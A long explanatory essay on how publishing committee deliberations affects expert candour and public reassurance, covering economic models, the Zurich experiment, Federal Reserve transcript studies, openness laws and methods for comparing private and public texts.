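Prat's model assumes that an expert's evidence is strong enough to change the best guess, an assumption that fits rare disasters badly. If a dam has a 6 per cent risk of failing, an engineer who must say either "it will fail" or "it will hold" should say it will hold. To find out who is good at judging such risks, outsiders would need each engineer's probability estimates for many dams.

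### Voting rules and effort

The effect of publicity also depends on how many members must agree before the committee can act. In *Decision making in committees*, Levy (2007) studies members who vote on a reform and each want a good reputation. If the reform needs a large majority and only the decision is published, members vote against it more often, which makes it even harder to pass. Publishing individual votes removes this effect, and the committee accepts reforms more readily. But she finds that a secret vote under the right rule may produce better decisions than an open one.

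If four of the five engineers had to agree before recommending an evacuation, Levy's result would favour publishing their votes. But in her model members can't talk to each other before they vote, and talking is most of what an expert committee does. Her shorter article of the same year, *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts*, also discusses the opposite danger, that decision-makers hide their private views when the public is watching.

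The models of Prat and of Visser and Swank cannot show the discipline effect, because their experts get information without effort and only decide how to use it. In *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012), members must work to get information, and publicity makes them work harder, so correct decisions become more likely. Publicity can have both effects on the same person. An engineer who knows that the minutes will name speakers might inspect the spillway, find a crack, and then play it down because nobody else has mentioned one.

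### The Zurich experiment

Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, combine two realistic features in one model: members can talk before they vote, and they know how good their own information is. They tested the model on students. The details below follow the version they circulated in 2016.

A committee of two must choose blue or red. Blue is the status quo, and red wins only if both members vote for it. Each colour is equally likely to be right. Each member has a one in four chance of being an expert, who knows the right colour. Otherwise, the member is a novice, who gets a hint that is correct 55 per cent of the time. Members know their own type but not their colleague's. They gain nothing from a correct decision. An observer rates how likely each of them is to be an expert, and they want that rating to be high.

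Members first tell each other which colour they favour, at the same moment. Next they can discuss how good their information is, and then they vote. Everyone learns the right colour, and the observer gives the ratings. Fehrler and Hughes compare three levels of transparency:

- Under secrecy, the observer sees only the committee's decision.
- Under mild transparency, the observer also sees how each member voted.
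- Under full transparency, the observer sees the votes and the whole discussion.

For a risk committee, these would amount to publishing a bare conclusion, a list of votes, and a transcript.

In the model, the observer of a secret committee has to rate both members alike, so they share an interest in getting the answer right. The model predicts that they tell each other everything and that a novice defers to an expert. Mistakes occur only when both are novices, which happens in 9 committees out of 16. Two novices get it wrong 45 per cent of the time, so the predicted error rate is about 25 per cent whichever colour is right.

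Under full transparency, no novice admits to being one, so claims of expertise carry no information. An expert never needs to change his mind, so a novice who announces blue and then votes red reveals that he is a novice. Members therefore vote for the colour they first announced, even when their colleague has given them reason to think it is wrong. Since red needs both votes, it now seldom passes. The predicted error rate rises to 56 per cent when red is right and falls to 11 per cent when blue is right.

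For mild transparency the prediction is the same as for secrecy, because members can still talk freely in private and then vote together.

In May 2013 Fehrler and Hughes ran six sessions at ETH Zurich with 132 students, two sessions for each level of transparency. Two students formed a committee and a third observed, with new groups in each of the 20 rounds. In every round the computer picked either a blue jar, which held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, or a red jar, which held 11 red and 9 blue. Experts received a ball of the jar's colour, while novices received one drawn at random. The second stage of the discussion was an open chat of 90 seconds. Observers earned more for rating committee members accurately, and members earned two points for each percentage point of the rating they received.

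The table gives the percentage of committees that chose the wrong colour, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| Level of transparency | Blue (status quo) was right | Red (change) was right | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 28.3 (25.3) | 25.8 (25.3) | 27.0 (25.3) |
| Mild transparency | 15.5 (25.3) | 46.1 (25.3) | 30.8 (25.3) |
| Full transparency | 15.8 (11.4) | 50.7 (56.1) | 33.3 (33.8) |

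Fully transparent committees failed to make a needed change about twice as often as secret ones, and made an unneeded change a little over half as often. Both differences are statistically significant. The rise in total errors, from 27 per cent under secrecy to 33 per cent under full transparency, is much less certain because each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points.

Members shared less information and lied more when an observer could read their chats. In secret, 92 per cent told their colleague whether they were an expert or a novice, and almost nobody lied. With an observer, only half stated a type. Most of those claimed to be experts, and 51 per cent of those claims were false. A novice who met a self-declared expert with the opposite colour always gave way in secret, but did so less than half the time when an observer was reading.

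The students were still more honest than the model predicts, since in the model no novice gives way under observation. But honesty cost them little, as a novice who switched to follow a self-declared expert lost 0.65 Swiss francs on average, from earnings of about 47 francs for two hours. A scientist whose next contract depends on looking sound has more to lose, but also cares whether the dam holds, and the students had no such reason to get the answer right.

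Fehrler and Hughes had expected mild transparency to work like secrecy, but its error rates were close to those of full transparency, because 19 per cent of experts lied about their colour. An expert who helps a novice to vote correctly makes it harder for the observer to tell them apart, and some experts seem to have kept their knowledge to themselves for this reason.

A common objection to transcripts is that members will settle matters beforehand in private. Fehrler and Hughes recount that Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, gave this warning about its interest-rate committee. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, derive the same result from a model before turning to that committee's records. In the Zurich experiment, private talk followed by public votes did not restore the frankness that the transcript had driven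 out.

The numbers are an uncertain guide to real committees. Fehrler and Hughes had only 14 independent groups of students, and pairs can't form factions or leave one person isolated against four. Members were given their information, so the experiment couldn't show the discipline effect. But it also made openness look better than it would in practice, because observers learned the right answer after every round. The public may wait years to learn whether an expert was right about a dam, and according to Prat's argument, conformity is worse when nobody can see the result.

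### When the status quo is "no warning"

An early version of *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* was subtitled "And Why That May Be A Good Thing". Publicity makes it hard for a committee to agree on a change, and some changes are mistakes. Someone who especially wants to avoid wrong changes may therefore prefer a watched committee, even if it makes more errors in total. With the error rates from Zurich, publicity is worthwhile if wrongly changing the status quo does more than about twice as much harm as wrongly keeping it.

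For most hazards the status quo is to issue no warning, so wrongly changing it means a false alarm and wrongly keeping it means a missed disaster. If safe and dangerous situations were equally common, publicity would help only where a false alarm did more than twice the harm of a missed disaster. That might hold for a minor food scare, where the illness is mild and a warning could ruin farmers, but it is very unlikely to hold for a dam above a town.

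Disasters are rare, which makes the comparison closer. Suppose committees meet 1,000 times about dams with a 6 per cent chance of failing, and the Zurich error rates apply. Publicity would prevent about 118 false alarms among the 940 safe dams and add about 15 missed disasters among the other 60. In the valley below the dam, a flood costs as much as 20 evacuations, so missing one costs 19 evacuations more than evacuating in time. The 15 missed floods would therefore add the cost of 285 evacuations, while publicity would save only 118. Publicity does more harm than good here, and would whenever the extra cost of missing a disaster exceeded the cost of about eight false alarms.

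These figures are only illustrative, because the students faced even odds and would have acted differently at 6 per cent. The direction of the effect is also disputed. Levy found that secrecy protects the status quo, while Fehrler and Hughes found, as they note themselves, that publicity does. Letting members talk does not by itself explain the conflict, because in Fehrler and Hughes's model even members who could not talk would, if their votes were secret, vote to overcome the voting rule. Their set-up is closer than Levy's to real risk committees, whose members do talk, but the evidence comes from pairs of students.

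The status quo is partly a matter of choice, however. If no official may say "no danger" until every expert has agreed to the words, silence becomes the status quo and reassurance becomes the change. On the same figures, publicity would then cut false reassurances from 28 to 16 in every 100 dangerous cases, but would raise the share of safe cases in which the committee withholds a justified reassurance from 26 to 51 per cent. At a 6 per cent risk, this is worthwhile if a false reassurance does more than about 31 times the harm of a needless silence. That may well be so when a false reassurance leads people to sleep in their houses and a needless silence only worries them. The British rule that a committee's chair and members clear announcements on its subject comes close to such a requirement.

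### Expecting to justify oneself

Economists usually assume that experts act strategically when they are watched. Psychologists have asked whether expecting to explain themselves changes how people think. In a typical experiment, researchers tell some participants that they will have to justify their answers to someone, and compare their judgements with those of participants who don't expect to.

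In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability improves thinking only under rather narrow conditions. People become more careful and self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reached their answer than about what it is. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it, while those who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they said.

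By these standards, the department that summoned the L'Aquila scientists was a poor audience. Its head had made clear to the regional councillor that he wanted calm, and at least two of the experts reported to him afterwards. Had the scientists known before the meeting that their discussion would be published, they would also have had readers with varied views to consider, which ought to encourage self-criticism. Publication would have had less effect on De Bernardinis, because he had already said "no danger" on camera before the meeting, and people who have taken a public position are likely to look for reasons why they were right.

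Later work has complicated the advice to judge people on their reasoning rather than their results. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, published in 2017 by Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues including Tetlock, reported a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for their reasoning, but the second group was better at passing useful knowledge to others. The tournament supplied a steady flow of questions with clear answers. A committee on dam failures might wait decades for enough results to show how well it had done, so reviewers would have to judge it mainly on its reasoning.

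### What the official stands to lose

In the dam example, the official who says there is "no danger" has different incentives from the engineers. A hypothetical example shows how much the timing of the record's publication matters.

Suppose the official knows the engineers' mean estimate of 6 per cent and is deciding whether to tell people in the valley that there is "no danger". The resulting calm is worth 10 to the official, in arbitrary units, and an honest statement is worth 0. If the dam fails and an inquiry then finds the minutes, the official loses 100.

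If the minutes must be published a year later, the official faces a 6 per cent chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 6. Giving the reassurance brings a prize of 10, so it is still worth 4 more than honesty and the official gives it. People in the valley hear the same reassurance as they would without the rule, even though publication is certain and the penalty is ten times the prize. The rule would deter the official only if the dam had more than a 10 per cent chance of failing.

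If the minutes are published the next morning, there is an 80 per cent chance that a journalist or political opponent compares them with the broadcast, and the official suffers a loss of 20 from the embarrassment. The expected loss is 16, which is more than the calm is worth, so the official does better to be honest. This penalty is a fifth of the earlier one, but it works because it can occur without a disaster.

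The example assumes that the official weighs gains and losses by their expected value, and that nobody looks up old minutes about a dam that held. It understates the deterrent because the official keeps the full benefit of the calm after being caught, and because it leaves out the inquiry that would still follow a collapse.

The chance that somebody notices is the least certain number. If it is 40 per cent instead of 80, the expected loss from prompt publication falls to 8 and the official reassures the valley after all. Publishing the minutes promptly deters the official only if the chance is above 50 per cent, or above 20 per cent if the official also fears the later inquiry.

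An official who hasn't asked the experts, or who sincerely believes a mistaken theory, as De Bernardinis may have done, makes no such calculation.

A calculating official can also avoid the penalty of 20 for a mismatch between the minutes and the broadcast by changing the minutes. If the official loses 5 by pressing the chair to write "no significant danger", the reassurance is again worth 5 more than honesty, and a journalist who compares the two texts will find almost nothing wrong. The engineers, who would rather not be seen to disagree, may not resist much.

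## What changed inside institutions when their records were opened

The committee that sets American interest rates had more at stake than the students in the Zurich experiment, who each risked losing less than a franc by admitting to being a novice. In 1993 its members learned that outsiders would read what they had said in closed meetings, which put their professional standing at risk. Economists have since compared the committee's discussions before and after that year in detail. Openness laws cover far more officials, but much of the evidence about the laws' effects consists of what officials say about themselves.

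### The tapes and the typescripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. At full strength, seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional banks join in its discussions, but only 12 of these 19 people vote at any one meeting. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, which did not name speakers. Members believed the tapes were then erased. Staff did record over them, but first typed a nearly verbatim transcript and kept it.

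In 1993 Congressman Henry Gonzalez, angry about the Fed's secrecy and leaks to the markets, pressed it to be more open. Most members of the Fed's policy committee learned about the transcripts of their past meetings during a conference call on 15 October. The chair, Alan Greenspan, opposed publication, telling Congress that members could not think aloud if their half-formed ideas would soon become public, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". But the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after five years. In February 1995 it formally extended the rule to new meetings, as members had expected.

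Economists treat this as a natural experiment because outside pressure forced a sudden change in the rule. They can compare what members said up to October 1993, when they thought no outsider would ever read the transcripts, with what mostly the same people said from November, when they expected the transcripts to be read in five years' time. A few members had heard about the typescripts earlier, which would make any difference between the two periods look slightly smaller than it was.

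### Fewer objections to the chair

Under Greenspan, each meeting had two main discussions. In the economic discussion, members took turns describing the state of the economy, usually from material they had gathered over several weeks. In the policy debate, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded. Then the committee voted.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared what members of the Fed's policy committee said in debates from 1989 to 1997. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposal, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, Meade and Stasavage also examined formal votes. The Fed had always published these, so releasing transcripts gave members no new reason to vote differently, and voting did not change. Members also became less likely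 to object in the debate and then vote for the proposal anyway.

Votes had never shown how much members disagreed. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, counted spoken disagreement over interest rates in the same period. By her corrected figures, voting members opposed Greenspan's rate 11.8 per cent of the time and non-voting members 19.3 per cent, but only 7.5 per cent of votes went against him. So voting members who objected aloud still voted with the chair at least a third of the time. Her original figures for spoken opposition were 28 and 34 per cent, so the correction leaves much less disagreement that publication could have suppressed.

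The drop in disagreement might have other causes. In *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017), the political scientists Gardner and Woolley point out that few members disagreed with Greenspan even before 1993 and that the drop was small. New members were more moderate than those they replaced, and Greenspan may have worked harder to get agreement.

A longer series of meetings answers part of this criticism, because it shows that the fall in disagreement does not depend on the choice of 1989 to 1997. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, a working paper by Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), covers 5,570 recommendations made at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. A member counts as disagreeing if their preferred interest rate was at least a quarter of a percentage point from the chair's. Governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time before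 the disclosure. Afterwards their disagreement rate fell by about 10 percentage points, and that of the regional presidents by about 4, after allowing for economic forecasts and members' backgrounds. But comparing the periods before and after cannot separate the effect of publication from that of other changes in the 1990s, such as Greenspan's growing fame.

### Newcomers and veterans

Andrea Prat, whose theoretical work had warned against publishing an expert's advice, helped to find a way to separate the effects of publication from those of other events. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares newcomers with veterans, on the assumption that reputation matters most to people who haven't yet made one. Whether publication makes members prepare harder or conform, the effect should be stronger among newcomers. A recession or a new fashion in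 economics cancels out of the comparison as long as it affects both groups equally.

The average committee member spoke 30 per cent more words in the policy debate after the disclosure but made 16 per cent fewer statements. Members also asked 29 per cent fewer questions and quoted 45 per cent more numbers. They seem to have moved from conversation to prepared speeches, much as Greenspan had feared. But the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interruptions, and central bankers everywhere may have been becoming more technical.

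Hansen and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation to measure what members talked about. This method treats a topic as a list of words, each with a probability, and a speech as a mixture of topics. Suppose that a speech is 70 per cent about inflation and 30 per cent about trade, and that "price" makes up 10 per cent of the words in the inflation topic and 2 per cent in the trade topic. The chance that any word in the speech is "price" is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6 per cent. The program starts without a list of topics and works backwards from the words members spoke to find the topics and mixtures that best account for them. It produced 40 topics, many of them easy to recognise, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices.

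The researchers then used Meade's record of who had disagreed with Greenspan to find which topics mattered for policy. A statistical procedure identified the topics that best distinguished members who wanted a higher or lower rate, 12 for the economic discussion and 10 for the policy debate. As a measure of conformity, the same procedure estimated from each member's choice of topics the probability that he or she was not disagreeing with the chair.

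For each measure they estimated an equation of this form:

measure = member's usual level + level at that meeting + *a* × experience + *b* × experience (after October 1993 only)

The coefficient *b* measures how the effect of experience, meaning years spent working in the Federal Reserve system, changed once members expected publication. For the count of numbers used in the economic discussion, *b* was −0.21. A newcomer's use of numbers therefore rose by about 4.2 more per meeting than that of a colleague with 20 more years in the system. This difference is about half the pre-1993 average of 8.3.

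The table gives the other results in the same way, as the change for a newcomer relative to a colleague with 20 more years' experience, expressed as a percentage of the average before the disclosure.

| What the researchers measured | Economic discussion | Policy debate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48 | +78 |
| Share of speech on data | +24 | No clear change |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34 |
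| Questions asked | No clear change | −52 |
| Similarity to the committee's average choice of topics | −7 | +5.5 |
| Concentration on a few topics | No clear change | +9 |
| Predicted probability of not disagreeing | Not measured | +3.5 |

In the economic discussion, which members could prepare for, newcomers brought more data and raised subjects that their colleagues did not, as the discipline effect predicts. In the policy debate, where they had to react to the chair, they spoke up less often, kept to a narrower set of subjects and sounded more like people who agreed with the chair. Better preparation and greater conformity seem to have occurred in the same people, often on the same day.

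Hansen and colleagues tested these results by repeating the analysis with an invented disclosure date of October 1990, when nothing had happened. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion appeared to jump by 47.5 per cent, almost exactly as much as after the real disclosure. The researchers attribute this to chance because the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, but it still makes that row of the table less reliable. The evidence is stronger for the other two signs of preparation, the numbers in the policy debate and the share of speech on data, because neither rose clearly around the invented date.

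The evidence that newcomers stopped disagreeing is also rather weak. The increase of 3.5 per cent comes from their choice of topics, and it is no longer statistically significant if the program sorts the words into 70 topics instead of 40. In Meade's direct record of who disagreed, newcomers again seemed to disagree less, but the difference was not statistically significant. The drop in questions and statements is much larger and is better evidence of caution.

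### Whether the better preparation was worth it

A committee could gain facts from its newcomers but lose their objections. To find out which mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence, reasoning that others will take up a member's topics if that member has something useful to say. Their method resembles the one Google developed, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. A member ranks highly if other influential members later speak about that member's topics.

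After the disclosure, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on the next meeting's policy debate rose by 0.8 to 5.5 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity between speeches, and their influence on what Greenspan said there rose by 1.6 to 12.4 per cent. The researchers give special weight to the result for Greenspan because his proposals always prevailed. They conclude that the extra information newcomers provided outweighed what they held back, and therefore that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

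That conclusion goes somewhat further than the measure supports. The measure counts newcomers as influential when their topics resemble what others say later, so a newcomer who had learned to talk about Greenspan's usual topics would also score well. Newcomers' influence rose most consistently from one policy debate to the next, but in those debates they had begun to sound more like everyone else. Their influence within a single meeting is better evidence because it starts from the economic discussion, where they had become more distinctive. That influence rose by 1.8 to 6.7 per cent on the committee as a whole, but the rise was uncertain for Greenspan alone. Hansen and colleagues also say that greater influence for newcomers doesn't prove that interest-rate decisions improved.

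Gardner and Woolley measured reasoning rather than influence. They compiled a dictionary of words and phrases that people use when they argue for something, and counted the sentences containing them in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3 per cent before the disclosure to 18.6 per cent afterwards, but the rise began when Greenspan became chair in August 1987, six years too early for publication to have started it. After controlling for the chair and economic conditions, they found that publication had no significant effect in either direction. Members spoke more formally for a while, using fewer contractions, but this mostly wore off.

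This result is compatible with fewer objections to the chair. A member who gives three careful reasons for supporting Greenspan scores higher in Gardner and Woolley's count than one who says "I think that's a mistake". Members may have argued as much as before, but more often on the chair's side. The studies do conflict over how much members talked to one another. Hansen and colleagues found fewer and longer statements, while Gardner and Woolley found no change in how often the speaker changed. This may be partly because Gardner and Woolley covered thirty years under several chairs, while Hansen and colleagues covered eight years under one.

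Meade and Stasavage assume that a committee loses information when its members disagree less. Iaryczower and colleagues dispute this. Some members were known for always wanting higher rates and others for always wanting lower ones. In their model, outsiders admire members who seem competent and unbiased, so a member who expects the records to be read has a reason to restrain that bias. The records are consistent with this. After the disclosure, the presidents, who tended to want higher rates, moved down towards the governors, and the governors moved up. Disagreement that comes from members' biases can fall without any loss of information.

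They estimate that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall. It helped in recessions and did harm in booms, but recessions were more common in their data. What counts as "right" depends heavily on the model. The researchers have no independent list of correct interest rates, so they use economic forecasts and the members' own recommendations to infer whether each moment called for higher or lower rates. If the whole committee misread the economy, the error would be hard to detect with this method.

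Iaryczower and colleagues also found that publication made the regional presidents more attentive to unemployment in their own regions. After 1993, presidents leaned further towards low rates if their region had higher unemployment than the country as a whole. In their model, larger differences between regions led to more mistakes under publication but had no effect under secrecy. Experts on a risk panel whose deliberations are published might likewise write for their own audience, such as an employer, a ministry or a profession.

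Publication probably made Fed members better prepared and more cautious about contradicting the chair, but it does not seem to have wrecked their discussions. In 2008, fifteen years into the new publication rules, members still argued while being recorded. The political science website Good Authority quotes Charles Plosser, the president of the Philadelphia Fed, warning his colleagues about letting the governors alone control monetary policy.

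### From interest rates to safety warnings

The Fed's committee differs from a panel on earthquakes or dams in ways that affect both results. Its members see new data every month and meet eight times a year, so they can prepare, and readers can eventually judge them. Quoting numbers is also a fair sign of preparation when the subject is the economy. The scientists who met in L'Aquila had only a day's notice, so publication would have had little chance to make them better prepared. Nearly all of their meeting resembled the Fed's policy debate, where members react to one another and to the chair, and where newcomers went quiet. An emergency panel may therefore suffer most of the harm from publication and get little of the benefit, while a standing committee with a regular timetable could do better.

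The delay also matters because readers of a Fed transcript already know how the economy turned out, and in Prat's earlier model publication is least worrying under that condition. Members also knew that many of them would have left by the time anyone read their remarks. If the L'Aquila meeting had been recorded and the transcript released under the Fed's rule, it would have appeared at the end of March 2014, almost five years after the earthquake and well after the first trial. Faster release would put much more pressure on members, for better and for worse, and the Fed studies can't show how they would respond.

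Such a long delay also weakens accountability. *Measuring Deliberative Conditions* (Gardner and Woolley, 2016) notes that the committee hardly mentioned credit default swaps, among the most troubled financial instruments of the 2008 crisis, before mid-2007 and did not discuss them at any length until January 2008. Nobody outside could have known this at the time. The 2008 transcripts came out in February 2014, a few weeks after Ben Bernanke had stepped down as chair, so Congress could no longer question him in that role. Commentators then judged him harshly. Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts* contrasts his academic work on the Great Depression with the committee's failure to see what was coming.

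All these studies measure how members talked to each other. None tests whether Fed officials described the committee's views to the public more accurately after 1993, so they provide little direct evidence on whether public reassurances matched private conclusions.

Based on the difference between the two discussions, Hansen and colleagues recommend publishing the part of a meeting for which members prepare and keeping the rest private. The Bank of England does roughly this. Its rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements of their positions on another. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after an eight-year delay. A risk panel could do the same within hours by talking privately and then putting each member's estimate and reasons on the record. But some of the most revealing exchanges happen in the private part. Under such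 a rule, the question about energy in the draft minutes from L'Aquila would have stayed unpublished.

### When members stop meeting as a group

People who don't want to speak on the record can speak outside the recorded meeting. Laurence Meyer, who became a Fed governor in 1996, recalled in his memoir that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Meyer arrived after the disclosure, so his account can't show whether publication started the practice. To test whether such visits could explain their findings, Hansen and colleagues looked only at the regional presidents, whom Greenspan did not visit in this way, and the results became stronger.

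The US Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 goes further than the Fed's rule. It requires federal agencies run by boards or commissions to announce their meetings and, with some exceptions, to hold them in public. The Fed's committee isn't bound by the act but tries to follow it closely, except that it meets in private. The act applies whenever enough members to make a decision discuss official business together, so on a five-member commission, two members can discuss a case privately but three can't.

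If the five engineers in the dam example worked under this rule, the one who put the risk at 20 per cent could visit each of the others in turn, but all five could compare estimates only in public or by sending the numbers through their assistants. The engineer with the highest estimate might get four polite replies and no argument.

Members of many US agencies seem to have stopped making decisions as a group after the Government in the Sunshine Act required them to meet in public. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reached this conclusion in 1984, drawing on a study of the act by David Welborn, William Lyons and Larry Thomas. Members dealt with each other one at a time or through their staff, and often voted in writing on papers that circulated from office to office. The conference noted that Congress had expected members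 to get used to open discussion in time, but they had not.

The finding rests largely on reports from agency members and their staff, who had reason to dislike the act, and the researchers had no secret transcripts from earlier years to check those reports against. But the complaint is more believable than a general warning about lost frankness, because the law gives members an obvious reason to talk in pairs, and written votes leave a record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, took the problem seriously enough to narrow its definition of a meeting in 1985 so that its commissioners could hold general discussions in private. The change was controversial, and the commission did not use it until 1999.

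### Thinner files and deleted messages

Freedom of information laws let anyone ask for documents that officials have already written, and the usual worry is that officials will respond by writing less. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's Freedom of Information Act in 2000, called himself a "nincompoop" for it in his memoirs because he had come to think that governments need confidentiality to discuss difficult decisions frankly.

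Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London looked for evidence of this effect in *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010). They interviewed officials and people who had made requests, among others, and found little sign that the act had made officials keep poorer records. Some officials described people being more careful about what they wrote down, but lack of time, the spread of email and the fear of leaks seemed to affect record-keeping more. Officials also had a reason to keep good notes, since a department that can't show why it made a decision may be in more trouble than one that has to release an awkward document.

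Interviews are a poor way to find out whether the act has discouraged frank advice, because an official who has stopped taking notes to avoid the law is unlikely to tell a researcher. Politicians who dislike the law have an incentive to overstate the effect. A House of Commons committee heard evidence from both sides in 2012 and concluded that it could not be certain whether the act had made advice less frank.

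In 2001 Canada's National Archives examined records from before and after the country's access law took effect in 1983, which avoided relying on anyone's account of what had changed. It found no evidence that the law had changed how officials kept records, though record-keeping was poor in general. This is useful evidence against a large effect, but archivists can't examine notes that nobody wrote, and offices changed so much over those years that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

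Inquiries with the power to demand evidence have found clear cases of evasion. In 2015 Elizabeth Denham, then British Columbia's information commissioner, investigated a complaint that a political aide had deleted a colleague's emails after someone requested records about a highway where many Indigenous women had disappeared or been killed. She found that the aide had deleted the emails, and that some staff "triple deleted" messages by deleting them, emptying the deleted items folder and then overriding the backup. The aide, who had denied the deletion under oath, later paid a fine for making false statements.

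Britain's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic came across a similar attitude in Scotland. In January 2024 it heard that Ken Thomson, a senior civil servant, had reminded colleagues in a WhatsApp group that their messages could be released under freedom of information law, and that they should know where to find the button to clear the chat. Scottish government policy was for staff to copy important points into the official record and then delete such messages, so deletion alone did not break the rules. But the reminder shows that officials were aware their messages might be disclosed.

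These cases prove that some officials destroy records to avoid disclosure, but not how common this is, because people open inquiries where they already suspect a problem. The cases also don't prove that openness laws drove conversation out of formal meetings, because officials who message each other on their phones today might have talked in a corridor in 1990, leaving no record.

### Japan's emergency minutes

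After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, it emerged that several of the Japanese government's emergency bodies had kept no minutes. The government revised its public records guidelines in 2012. When the cabinet declares a "historic emergency", the guidelines require bodies that make or approve policy to record who said what. Bodies that do not make decisions need only record their activities, such as who took part, what they worked on and what they established.

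In March 2020, the government declared the Covid-19 pandemic a historic emergency, the first time it had made such a declaration. A panel of medical experts was already advising ministers and explaining the disease to the public on television. In May, journalists found that the panel's published summaries left out who had expressed which view and that the government did not plan to publish fuller minutes. Ministers replied that the stricter record-keeping rule did not apply because the panel only gave advice, and that its members had agreed at the start to leave out names so that they could speak freely.

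Some members then said publicly that they did not mind being named. In June the minister in charge, Yasutoshi Nishimura, agreed to name speakers in future summaries. He also said that stenographers had taken down the earlier meetings and that the government would keep the transcripts, which would normally become public after ten years. Within weeks the government replaced the panel with a new body.

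The reform had followed a failure to record an emergency, but its stricter part covered the people who made decisions and left out the experts who advised them. Readers of the records could learn that ministers had approved a policy, but they could not check whether the experts supported it. The advisory meeting matters most to anyone comparing a reassurance with the advice behind it. The dispute also suggests that officials' claims about what experts need to speak freely deserve some scepticism, since several of the experts in this case disagreed.

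## Measuring the gap by comparing private and public documents

The L'Aquila judges read the minutes and the television interviews side by side, and disagreed about whether they matched. Researchers have looked for ways to compare private and public texts that depend less on the reader's judgment. They can use a computer to score how similar the two texts are. If a committee makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, they can test whether the private text predicts the next decision better than the public one. They can also split the private text into separate statements and count how many reappear in public. Most of this work concerns the Federal Reserve or American drug regulation, where researchers have been able to read both versions.

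### Scoring how similar two texts are

The simplest similarity score is based on shared words. To compare "failure is unlikely" with "failure is likely", a program lists the four different words (failure, is, unlikely, likely) and gives each sentence a 1 for each word it contains and a 0 for each it lacks. The sentences become (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results gives 2. Dividing that by the product of the lists' geometric lengths, √3 × √3, gives a *cosine similarity* of 0.67, where 0 means the sentences share no words and 1 means they use exactly the same words. "The dam should hold" scores 0 against "failure is unlikely", although it means nearly the same.

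Newer methods use an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, even if their wording differs. In 2026 Humann, Kanelis and colleagues used embeddings to find out what the Fed's minutes add to the statement and the chair's opening remarks, which come out about three weeks earlier. They compared each paragraph of the minutes with the closest paragraph in the earlier texts, and gave it a higher novelty score the further apart the two were.

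Interest rates tended to move more when the minutes were more novel, which suggests that traders learned something from them. In August 2022, for example, the minutes revealed that many members saw a risk of raising rates further than necessary, and the yield on two-year government bonds fell by about 0.05 percentage points within half an hour. But because both texts were public, these scores can't measure what the Fed kept private, only what it held back for three weeks.

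Apel, Blix Grimaldi and Hull's *How Much Information Do Monetary Policy Committees Disclose?* (2019) summarises Acosta's *FOMC Responses to Calls for Transparency* (2015), which compares the Fed's minutes with its transcripts using an older similarity measure. Acosta found that the Fed had generally become more transparent since 1976, and that its 1993 decision to publish transcripts significantly improved transparency.

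This is fairly direct evidence that publishing a record can bring the public account closer to the private discussion. But the two may have grown closer either because the minutes became fuller or because the discussion itself changed. Hansen and colleagues found that members moved towards prepared speeches after 1993, and a prepared speech is easier to summarise faithfully than an argument.

### Predicting the next decision

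If the minutes contain everything that matters for future policy, reading the transcript as well should not help someone predict the committee's next decision. Apel and colleagues tested this in a study published in a journal in 2022. The figures here come from their 2019 working paper, which covers 136 meetings between 1993 and 2012.

They first measured how strongly each document leaned towards higher interest rates. A program counted phrases pointing that way, such as "inflation" within seven words of "rising", and phrases pointing towards lower rates. To get the score, they subtracted the second count from the first, divided the result by the total of the two counts, and added 1. A document with 30 phrases for higher rates and 20 for lower rates scores 1 + 10/50, or 1.2.

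On average the transcripts scored 1.18 and the minutes 1.17, so the minutes had no overall slant. The two differed most around the 2001 recession. The transcripts leaned further towards lower rates before it and further towards higher rates during the recovery, so the minutes seem to have understated the committee's view in both directions.

The minutes helped predict whether the committee would raise, cut or hold rates at its next meeting, even after allowing for inflation, employment, share prices and other public data. But once Apel and colleagues added the transcripts, the minutes' contribution was no longer statistically significant. A transcript score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 14-percentage-point higher chance of a rate increase. The 2022 version also allows for the prices of futures contracts, which reflect investors' bets on coming rates, and the transcripts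 still added predictive information.

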